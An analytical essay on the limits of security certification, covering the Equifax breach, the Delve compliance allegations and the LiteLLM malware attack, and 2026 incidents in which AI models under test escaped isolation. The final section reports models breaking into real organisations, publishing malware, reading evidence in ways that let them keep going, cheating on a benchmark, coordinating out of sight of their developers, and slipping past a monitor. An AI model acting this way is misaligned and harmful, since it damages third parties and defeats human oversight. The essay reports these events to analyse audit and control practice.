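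Most of this is a gap between policy and practice, but the rule itself also had a weakness, because an intruder could get in before the 48 hours were up. On 10 March, the day after the internal email, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems, found the vulnerable portal and confirmed that they could run commands there, though they took no data. Patching at the deadline, on 11 March, would still have closed the hole nine weeks before the theft began.

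### What Equifax's own auditors had found in 2015

Two years before the breach, Equifax's internal auditors examined how the company installed patches. According to the Senate investigators, the auditors found a backlog of over 8,500 known, unpatched vulnerabilities, more than 1,000 of them on systems reachable from outside the company. Equifax was missing the deadlines in its own patching policy. The auditors called this an "honor system" in which the security team told people to patch but nobody made sure that they had.

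They also found that Equifax had no complete inventory of its IT systems. This probably mattered more than the backlog, because a company that does not know which machines run Struts cannot tell whom to warn, where to scan or whether every one has been patched.

Equifax left several of the problems found in its 2015 audit unresolved and did not carry out a follow-up audit before the breach. The events of March 2017 closely matched the 2015 findings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, made the same criticism in its July 2019 complaint, alleging that Equifax ordered the patch to be installed within 48 hours but did not check that the responsible employees had installed it.

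Equifax's former chief executive blamed the failure to patch on an individual's error. The company dismissed a senior vice-president who was one of more than 400 recipients of the 9 March email and had not forwarded it. The House investigators put more weight on the company's structure, in which the chief security officer reported to the head of the legal department while the people who installed patches worked under the chief information officer. They described an "execution gap" between writing IT policy and carrying it out, which is close to Meyer and Rowan's concept of decoupling.

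The 2015 audit also shows that internal audits, which ISO 27001 requires, can work. Equifax's internal auditors examined operations and reported unwelcome results. The standard also requires organizations to correct the problems an audit finds, and Equifax failed at that step.

### Who certified Equifax, and for what

The Business Information Industry Association, a trade body, summarised a MarketWatch investigation of the certificate in *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*. According to this summary, EY CertifyPoint is a subsidiary of Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that audited Equifax's financial statements. The subsidiary had audited and certified Equifax's processes for updating software, fixing bugs and detecting intrusions, the same processes that failed in the breach.

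The firm's certification work therefore supported its financial audit because, as BIIA explains, a financial auditor relies on ISO certifications when it assesses the controls over systems that support financial reporting. An EY auditor who doubted the certificate would have been doubting a sister company's work, and a critical finding from either team could have caused trouble for the other. Vumetric's *Conflicted External Auditors at Heart of Equifax Data Breach* (2018) relays the charge that this arrangement may have discouraged both teams from reporting problems. The charge is based on incentives, without evidence that either team found a problem and kept quiet. An auditor with no ties to EY could have missed the same things by reading only documents.

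It is unclear what the certificate covered. BIIA refers to an "ISO certification" without naming the standard. ISO 27001 is the most likely candidate, given the processes involved, and a security brochure from Equifax (2021) lists "ISO 27001-global certification" among the company's credentials. But the brochure may postdate the breach, and "global" could describe either the certificate's reach or the standard's standing. Neither source establishes that the dispute portal was in scope, so they don't support the claim that attackers broke into an ISO 27001-certified system.

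The suspension is weak evidence that the certificate covered the breached portal. A certification body normally suspends a certificate when the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, although a client can also ask for suspension. EY CertifyPoint would have had less reason to suspend a certificate for a business unit that the breach had not touched. But if the portal was out of scope, a security team or patching process that served both it and the certified unit would still have been reason enough.

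### Scope as an explanation

When a certified company suffers a breach, its certifier can often reply, quite possibly correctly, that the attackers got into something the certificate did not cover. Fewer than half of the certified German companies that Mirtsch and colleagues surveyed had certified the whole organisation. Equifax has certificates for individual companies in the group. Its Indian business, Equifax Credit Information Services Ltd., announces an ISO/IEC 27001:2013 certificate in its own name. A breach in Georgia would not be evidence of whether the Indian company deserved that certificate.

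Few outsiders ask for the scope statement. A customer who sees "Equifax" and "ISO 27001" on the same page will tend to assume that the certificate covers the data they care about.

Attackers can also enter through systems outside a certificate's scope. If a certificate had covered some of the 48 unrelated databases but not the portal, the attackers would still have come in through the portal and used valid passwords to take data from the certified databases. An auditor reviewing the scope could reasonably have asked what else on the network could reach those databases. If nobody asks, a narrow scope can exclude the weakest system while the data inside the scope remains exposed to it.

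Data can also cross the boundary in the other direction. Equifax's British company, Equifax Ltd, had sent customers' data to its American parent for processing, and the breach exposed information on about 13.8 million people in the United Kingdom. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, found that Equifax Ltd had failed to supervise how its parent protected the data. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2023) imposed a penalty of £11,164,400, after a 30% discount for settling. A certificate covering only the British offices could have been accurate without helping those customers, because the parent was processing their data.

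### Which audit would have found what

An existence check would have found very little wrong with Equifax's patching, because the company had a policy with a strict deadline, a procedure for circulating warnings, a scanner and a device for inspecting traffic. The table gives the shallowest kind of audit that would probably have exposed each failure, assuming the auditor could look at the systems involved.

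| Failure | Depth needed | What the auditor would do |
|---|---|---|
| Patches overdue across the company | Operation check | Compare installation dates with the policy's deadlines |
| Warnings sent to an out-of-date list | Operation check | Compare the list with the people now responsible for each system |
| Scanner missed the portal | Outcome test | Place a known flaw on a test server, in a lower directory, and run the scan |
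| Encrypted traffic not inspected | Operation check, if the expiry records were complete; otherwise outcome test | Look for lapsed digital certificates, or send a harmless imitation attack and wait for an alert |
| Stored passwords opened other databases | Outcome test | Have a hired tester start from the portal and see how far they get |

The scanner's failure is the hardest one for an auditor to catch from records. Equifax ran the scan and would have had a record showing that it finished and found no flaw on the portal. An auditor checking whether the control operated would have counted that as a success.

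A sample of patching tickets would also have missed the portal, just as a sample of access-removal tickets misses leavers whom nobody reported to IT. The auditor needs a list of systems from a source other than the patching team, and the 2015 audit had found that Equifax had no complete list.

An annual audit is much better suited to finding a safeguard that has stopped working than to finding one missing patch. The Struts flaw became public on 7 March, and the theft began 67 days later, on 13 May. A technical test on a random day of the year would have had about an 18% chance of falling in that window, and before 7 March there was no published flaw to find. The traffic device was not working for 19 months, so auditors who tested it every year would almost certainly have caught the failure.

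The easiest useful step for an outside auditor would have been to ask for the 2015 internal audit, pick the most serious findings and demand evidence that Equifax had corrected each one. This would have required no testing. The public record does not show whether EY CertifyPoint did this, and its auditors might have had no reason to if the certificate covered a different part of the business.

### What a certificate does not promise

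Defenders of certification can point out that an ISO 27001 certificate is not a guarantee against breaches. The standard requires an organisation to reduce its risks to a level it has chosen to accept, which is above zero. Good processes also fail occasionally. If a company has 100 servers with a critical flaw, and each independently has a 99% chance of being patched on time, the chance that all 100 are patched on time is only about 37%. One unpatched server can be enough for an attacker, so a breach alone is weak evidence of whether the certificate was justified. A single breach, however large, also can't show whether certified companies are breached less often.

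This is a good answer to anyone who treats the Equifax breach as proof that ISO 27001 is worthless, but it is a weaker answer to the 2015 audit, because the standard requires an organisation to correct the failures it finds. Equifax had a documented backlog of thousands of vulnerabilities, a much larger failure than one unpatched server in a hundred. It could also have taken its patching deadline seriously. TransUnion, a competitor that received the same warning, began patching within days, according to the Senate investigators. If the patching process was in the certificate's scope, the certifier should have had to explain why the audit's findings did not count as a nonconformity.

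After the breach, some of Equifax's customers assessed its controls themselves instead of relying on other people's assurances. GAO reports that the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service each did this and found a number of lower-level technical problems for Equifax to fix. Under a 2019 settlement with the FTC, which cost Equifax at least $575 million, the company must have an independent assessor examine its security programme every two years. The assessor must do its own sampling, interview employees and state the evidence for its conclusions, and the FTC can approve or reject the assessor Equifax proposes.

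## Delve and LiteLLM: ready-made compliance evidence in 2026

Equifax had a real patching rule and real internal auditors but didn't act on either. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, an American start-up that helps companies obtain security certificates, of giving customers records of work nobody had done. Days later, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that lets software call many AI models through one interface. LiteLLM had obtained an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report through Delve, so people quickly linked the two stories, although the attack is weak evidence for or against the accusation.

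A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a service provider's security controls. It is common in the United States, and companies often hold one alongside an ISO 27001 certificate. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period, typically three months for Delve's customers.

### What compliance software ordinarily does

A company preparing for an audit has to write policies, assess its risks and collect evidence that its controls operate. Doing this by hand takes weeks of work with spreadsheets and screenshots. Compliance automation software supplies template policies and a list of tasks, and connects to the company's systems to read their settings. The auditor then logs in to the software to examine the evidence.

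Dozens of vendors sell such tools, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026), which appeared before the accusations. Most vendors aren't accounting firms, so they can't sign a SOC 2 report. Some refer customers to a network of firms that can. These firms are often small and sometimes have operations overseas.

None of this is improper in itself. A template policy does no harm if the company edits it to describe what staff actually do. A vendor can also help a customer draft the part of a SOC 2 report that describes the customer's own systems. But the tests and conclusions have to be the auditor's own. Amy Pawlicki, a vice-president of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, made the same distinction in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. Pawlicki welcomed tools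 that organise evidence but objected to vendors that draft boilerplate reports for an accountant to sign without examining anything.

### The leaked files

In late December 2025, several hundred Delve customers received an email saying that anyone could open an internal Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the email was AI-generated and its claims were false. Some customers compared notes, and DeepDelver (2026) published their findings in *Delve* on 19 March 2026.

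The spreadsheet led to 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were ISO 27001 registration forms. The comparison of texts is therefore evidence about SOC 2 only. One stock sentence about scanning devices appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. The description of the network was the same for every cloud provider, except for the provider's name.

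In its own sections of all 259 Type II reports, the auditor recorded that four controls could not be tested because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to these reports, no company had suffered a security incident, changed a key person's role or lost a customer. The fourth control was insurance, which the auditor said could not be tested because there had been no cyber incidents. One of these conclusions was missing the same verb in every report. If each company had only a 2% chance of losing a customer during the period, the chance that none of the 259 did would be 0.98²⁵⁹, or about 0.5%. With a more realistic 10% chance each, it would be less than one in 500 billion.

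Some drafts also contained the test results and the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a description of its business. One report named one audit firm on its cover but gave another firm's licence number.

DeepDelver's claims about fabricated evidence rely more on customers' accounts and screenshots, which are harder for outsiders to check. Delve's platform offered pre-written minutes of a board meeting, ten standard risks and three imaginary security incidents with responses, and customers could fill in the blanks and accept them. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted minutes for a meeting that never took place, and alleges that Delve recorded training, background checks and device checks for employees who had done none of them.

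| Part of the work | Ordinary practice | What DeepDelver alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | The customer edits a template to fit | Customers adopted policies describing software they did not have |
| Evidence | Software reads settings, or staff upload screenshots | Delve supplied invented meetings and exercises, and passing results for staff who had done nothing |
| Description of systems | The customer writes it, perhaps with help | Nearly every customer had the same text |
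| Tests and conclusions | The auditor designs the tests, runs them and writes up the results | Delve wrote the results before the audit |

### Delve's replies

Delve denied the accusations the next day. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company does not issue audit reports. According to the response, Delve gives auditors access to the evidence and supplies a draft report for the customer to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve said reports resemble each other because customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards, and that the board minutes were templates customers were responsible for correcting. It added that customers could choose their own auditor, and that the firms in its network were established and accredited.

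The two sides therefore agree that Delve produced draft reports from templates. They disagree about whether an auditor then tested anything and changed the draft to match. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports for two companies, Ziina and Cluely, and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature. It claims the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. If that is right, it is hard to see how anyone tested independently, since an auditor who had examined 259 companies would almost certainly have found a departed customer. Delve's reply doesn't explain the identical conclusions. But Lovable, a well-known AI start-up and Delve customer, used a different audit firm, and DeepDelver concedes that this firm's tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable.

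About two weeks later, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said the company was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offering free repeat audits and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". He did not admit that the automation had written auditors' conclusions. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen the data for a smear campaign. The files could be genuine even if that is true, and Kaushik described the stolen spreadsheet as Delve's own. DeepDelver later released a video and Slack messages as further proof, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'*.

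### Official responses

The AICPA says on its ethics page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It can discipline its own members and refer unlicensed firms to the state boards that regulate accountants. The inquiry alone does not show that the allegations are true, and in May 2026 Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still described the matter as allegations.

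The institute has also changed how it inspects SOC 2 work in general. Accounting firms check each other's work through peer review. In May 2026 the institute warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Where the risk looks high, a reviewer may now compare about five engagements from one firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the firm did not follow professional standards.

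Private organisations acted before there was an official result. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked it to leave in early April, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several customers, including Lovable, had announced moves to rival platforms. These decisions show a loss of trust, but neither Y Combinator nor the customers had to prove anything to make them.

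### How the malware got into LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026, five days after DeepDelver's post, attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the altered versions searched a victim's machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own.

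A researcher named McMahon found the malware because a bug in it crashed his computer, according to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026). Without the bug, the theft might have continued for much longer.

*Security Townhall Updates*, a public account of the incident by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes how the attackers got in through a vulnerability scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM's build system, which tests the code and publishes new versions, ran Trivy without "pinning" it to one known version, and at some point it ran a version that attackers had already compromised. Every step of the build shared one environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The compromised scanner could read those credentials, and the attackers used them to publish their own versions of LiteLLM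 directly.

The theft was particularly dangerous for AI companies because an AI gateway often runs where the keys to several model providers are stored. A company could have installed the malware without choosing LiteLLM, since some frameworks for building AI agents install LiteLLM automatically. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed either version to replace every password and key on the affected machines. Its own cloud service and its official packaged version were not affected. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware could spread through clusters of servers, but that none of its own users were affected. LiteLLM's notices don't identify any victims, so they don't show how much the attackers obtained.

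On 25 March LiteLLM's website still advertised its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate. Five days later the company announced that it would seek both again, with Delve's competitor Vanta. Dholakia wrote in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company was also looking for independent auditors, and Digital Today reported that LiteLLM's technology chief said it would choose the auditor itself. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later announced a new SOC 2 report but said the ISO 27001 recertification was still under way.

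### Whether an honest audit would have prevented the attack

An honest auditor could have found all three weaknesses LiteLLM described, because they were visible in the build system's configuration. The timing of the audit would have mattered less than for Equifax's missing patch, because these weaknesses were part of the design and had probably been there for some time. They were also fairly easy to fix. Within three days of the attack, the company had replaced its credentials and pinned some of its build tools, and it added a free tool that flags unpinned software.

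But many honest auditors would not have checked the credentials for publishing software. A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that the company lists, and an ISO 27001 auditor starts from the company's own risk assessment. If neither document mentions those credentials, the auditor may never ask about them. An auditor might well have checked that LiteLLM scanned its code for vulnerabilities. The records would have shown the scans running as planned, and the control would have passed, even though the attackers got in through the scanner. LiteLLM could have had this means-ends gap and still held an entirely truthful certificate.

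An outcome test would have been much more likely to find the exposed publishing credentials. The auditor could have placed a harmless program in the scanning step and listed every secret it could read, and the credentials would have appeared at once. The auditor would have decided whether to run such a test.

An honest audit would therefore have reduced the risk somewhat, mostly if the auditor happened to examine the build system. It would be wrong to say that Delve's alleged misconduct caused the attack, and the attack is weak evidence that LiteLLM's own certificates did not reflect its actual security practices.

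### Invented records and rules nobody follows

Much of what DeepDelver describes is ordinary decoupling. For example, a company adopts a policy that requires a password manager but never buys one. A competent auditor would find this gap between policy and practice by asking to see the password manager.

Minutes of a meeting that never took place are a different problem, because the auditor's usual evidence is false. Checking more records doesn't help, because every invented record shows success. The auditor needs evidence that neither the company nor its software vendor prepared for her. For example, she could ask two directors separately what they discussed, or take the list of laptops from purchase invoices instead of the compliance platform. If the auditor's conclusions were also written in advance, even accurate records would make no difference, because nobody checked them.

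A shared template also spreads one false statement to hundreds of companies. Delve's customers could publish a "trust page" listing their security measures, and DeepDelver found the same 51 controls on 321 of 322 such pages. The writer's company was able to publish its page before it had done any of the work. The repetition shows only when someone compares several pages or reports, and few people outside the vendor and the audit firm can compare SOC 2 reports because they are confidential. The AICPA's new comparison of about five reports should catch crude copying, but it would be less useful against a vendor that used a language model to vary the wording for each customer.

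### Cheap certificates and the buyers who accept them

Delve first offered the writer's company a SOC 2 report for $15,000. When the company mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. The company says it received only an automated scan. When DeepDelver contacted an audit firm directly, the firm quoted under $2,000 for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 together. Even at $100 an hour, that pays for fewer than 20 hours of work for both audits. Accredited certification bodies must follow binding rules on ISO 27001 audit time, and a body that follows them would have difficulty matching that price.

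Honest firms have to compete with such prices. Sean Linton, an audit partner who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that mid-sized firms face "intense fee pressures". A careful audit costs more, takes longer and is more likely to produce findings that the customer has to explain to its own clients. If those clients can't tell a careful report from a careless one, the customer gains little commercially by paying for the careful one. Pawlicki maintains, however, that most SOC 2 reports come from firms that do the work properly.

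Speed attracts customers for a similar reason. The writer's company spent about four hours on Delve's process, plus two hours per employee, but over 200 hours when it later did the work properly. A start-up whose contract depends on a certificate can lose the sale if it takes the slower route. Jeff Brown, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), thought the case showed how far the market had put speed ahead of effective controls.

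Buyers contribute to this when they ask for a report and don't read it. Many of the large companies that the writer's firm sold to never opened its SOC 2 report or its trust page. Others asked for its penetration test results and latest risk assessment, but the firm had no test to show and only Delve's standard list of risks. It lost several deals while trying to do the missing work.

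## AI developers' ISO certificates and the 2026 failures of test isolation

Like LiteLLM, several of the largest AI developers hold an ISO 27001 certificate. Some are also certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each confirmed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems, although the tests should have run without internet access. These failures count against the certificates only if their scope included the test environments.

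### Who holds which certificate

Anthropic lists ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 on a support page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API (through which other companies' software uses its models). Anthropic (2025) announced the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and named Schellman, which ANAB accredits, as the certification body. Neither the announcement nor the public registry entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), gives the certificate's scope. A customer has to look for the scope in Anthropic's online Trust Center, where the company posted the certificate. Homewood and colleagues mention Anthropic's ISO 27001 certificate when they argue that the security benefits of giving outside reviewers access may outweigh the risks.

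According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, its ISO 27001 certificate covers the management systems behind the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) adds the versions of ChatGPT for healthcare and for teachers, and the coding assistant Codex. OpenAI describes the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 system more broadly, as its "consumer and business AI products and models". Neither page names a certifier, but OpenAI's *Trust Portal* publicly displays the ISO 27001 certificate and lists a Statement of Applicability.

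According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, Google's certificate for that standard covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. EY CertifyPoint (2024), which had also certified Equifax, issued an older ISO 27001 certificate to Google. Most of its six pages list data centres and offices, and it limits the scope to enterprise customers and "selected production infrastructure". Google excluded none of the 93 Annex A controls within that scope. The certificate expired in May 2024, and Google Cloud (2026) now lists the services in scope one by one.

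Other large companies have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for particular products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained one for four of its AI services. Microsoft has one from the certifier Mastermind for 365 Copilot and Business Chat, and IBM has one from Schellman for its Granite models. When the think tank CEPA named certificate holders in August 2026, it did not include Meta.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for

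ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. CEPA summarises it as requiring a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. The assessment firm Coalfire points out that the standard's clauses have the same numbers and titles as those in ISO 27001, so a company can run the two management systems as one. As under ISO 27001, the company assesses its own risks, chooses its own controls and explains the choice in a Statement of Applicability. The main addition is an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and society, whereas an ISO 27001 risk assessment covers the organisation's own information.

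ISO/IEC 42006 followed in 2025, with rules for firms that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. It supplements the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, much as ISO/IEC 27006-1 does for information security. Some certificates, such as the one AWS obtained in November 2024, are older than these rules. Accreditation is also recent in some countries. UKAS accredited its first certifier for the standard, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026, and BSI (2026) announced in March that ANAB had accredited it too.

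To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor examines how the company manages AI, but this does not establish that a given model is safe. CEPA notes that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will give accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude. Google Cloud acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A developer could therefore write down a process for deciding when a model is safe to release, follow it every time, and still release a dangerous model because the tests in the process were poor. The certificate could remain valid despite this means-ends gap.

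Some certifiers are open about such limits. EY CertifyPoint states on Google's ISO 27001 certificate that auditors only take samples, so the document does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". Its certificate for Google's quality management has the same language about sampling (EY CertifyPoint, 2026).

Developers also change their models and tests much faster than they renew certificates. Anthropic first ran cybersecurity tests on a model in February 2025, a month after it announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which would normally last three years. The auditors who granted the certificate can't have examined those tests. Auditors could have examined them in later surveillance audits, but those cover only part of the system. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings, but that audit had the same limit.

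By contrast, the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, to control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not the providers think those harms matter. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a standard on how these providers should organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate brings no such presumption. Anda Bologa, who wrote CEPA's comparison, considers the two standards overlapping but not interchangeable, and expects companies to adopt both. The EU has postponed some of the high-risk obligations until 2027 and 2028, so for now corporate customers are more likely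 to see the ISO certificate.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic then began searching its own records on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems.

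In each case the model was attempting a "capture the flag" exercise, which involves breaking into a fictional company's machine and retrieving a hidden piece of information. Anthropic uses these exercises to learn what a model can do before release, so it runs them without the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for hacking. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

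Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and in four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the package repository that LiteLLM's attackers had used in March. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

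Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and was about to review the incidents. Anthropic reported this in September, after widening the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Preparing for an outside review had exposed something the company had overlooked, as it had for some of the people Danylak and colleagues interviewed.

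Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as mainly an operational failure, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. By September it thought it had relied too much on those statements. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points with altered evidence, and found that making the systems look more real did not meaningfully change what the model did unless the evidence was unambiguous, which was the only case in which it stopped. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

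In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

Anthropic had some monitoring that might have revealed the problem earlier. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but mostly used automated reviewers to check a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works poorly for events this rare. The first search found six harmful runs in total. A random 1% sample of all runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

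Reading every transcript would not have fully solved this either. Anthropic later tried a new monitor, designed to review completed runs, on the three main incidents. It missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. An auditor who relies on a company's own account of its controls can make a similar mistake.

### Anthropic's remedies

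Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". The company conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent much of the spring strengthening its internal security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this effort missed evaluations, especially those in outside firms' environments.

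Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human, and it moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation. It also asked every external organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to agree to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, check that the exercise can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. It asked them to instruct the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access, which may be false.

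External tests have resumed under these practices. The practices are written rules for another company's staff, so Anthropic still needs a way to check whether the testers follow them. METR is separately investigating what went wrong. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

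### Meta, Google and OpenAI

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) identifies the model as Muse Spark and quotes a spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

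Irregular was also testing Google's Gemini models when they got into three companies' servers in May. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) again attributes this to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google learned of it at the end of July but felt it did not have to tell the public, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). Google confirmed the intrusions in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

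One supplier was therefore involved at three developers, but the companies' accounts don't show whether it made one mistake or several. A shared supplier can spread an error as widely as a shared compliance template can. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter in August that called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

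In July, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software that isolated them, not through a connection someone had left open. They found the flaw while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Fortune reported that, before the breach, they had also used an internal messaging board to help each other without the company's knowledge.

### Gap or plain error

The open internet connections look like plain errors. They do not fit Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, in which an organisation keeps up a structure for outsiders. No customer or regulator is known to have asked for proof of isolation, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that isolation was missing or gained anything from its absence.

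It is harder to explain why the errors lasted so long. Anthropic's first known incident was in January, but it did not discover the problem until late July. It has acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped. If a written rule already required those checks, staff broke it, which would be a policy-practice gap. But Anthropic mentions no such rule, and in August it listed a process for verifying isolation among the defences it had needed. A means-ends gap is therefore more likely, meaning that staff followed the procedures but the procedures did not keep the models offline.

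Anthropic's training provides a clearer example of a gap between policy and practice. The company tries hard not to train models on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic found that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of training runs to do this. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month from April and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for various faults. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The gap was unintentional, but an auditor comparing the company's rule with its records could have found it.

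| Event | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internet left open in tests of Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models | Plain error | The companies blame a misconfiguration |
| Anthropic's failure to notice for months | Probably a means-ends gap | It relied on the configuration and mentions no rule requiring a check |
| Anthropic's accidental training on chains of thought | Policy-practice gap | The company meant to avoid this, and its software did it anyway |
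| OpenAI's escape in July | Means-ends gap | Isolation was in place, and the models got through it |

For Google and Meta, the classification rests mainly on brief statements in which each company blames its supplier. A full account might show that they too lacked a check, or that they had one and skipped it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a further incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a failure of isolation.

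### Whether the certificates covered the tests

The published ISO 27001 scopes do not mention the environments where these incidents happened. OpenAI's scope lists products that customers buy, and Google's lists cloud services. Anthropic presents its certificate on a page about commercial products. It ran the tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems.

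It is less clear whether the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover test environments. OpenAI's covers "models" as well as products, in the company's role as an AI producer, and a producer has to train and test its models. Anthropic said its certificate validates, among other things, "rigorous testing and monitoring". An auditor might have read either scope as including test environments, but neither description settles the question. As with Equifax's dispute portal, the incidents are therefore not evidence of how well the certifiers did their work.

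Even a wider ISO 27001 scope might have made little difference. Under the standard, a company starts by assessing risks to its own information, but the danger here was to third parties whose systems the models could reach. The test environments held fictional companies and invented secrets, and Anthropic remarked in July that such an environment "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside it is real. An honest risk assessment could have reached the same conclusion, and the company could then have chosen light controls and passed its audit.

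The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 is a better place to record that danger, because the assessment covers effects on people outside the company. An auditor could ask whether a developer's assessment includes models under test as well as released products, and then have someone try to reach the internet from inside the test environment.

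## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: who wrote, changed and checked it

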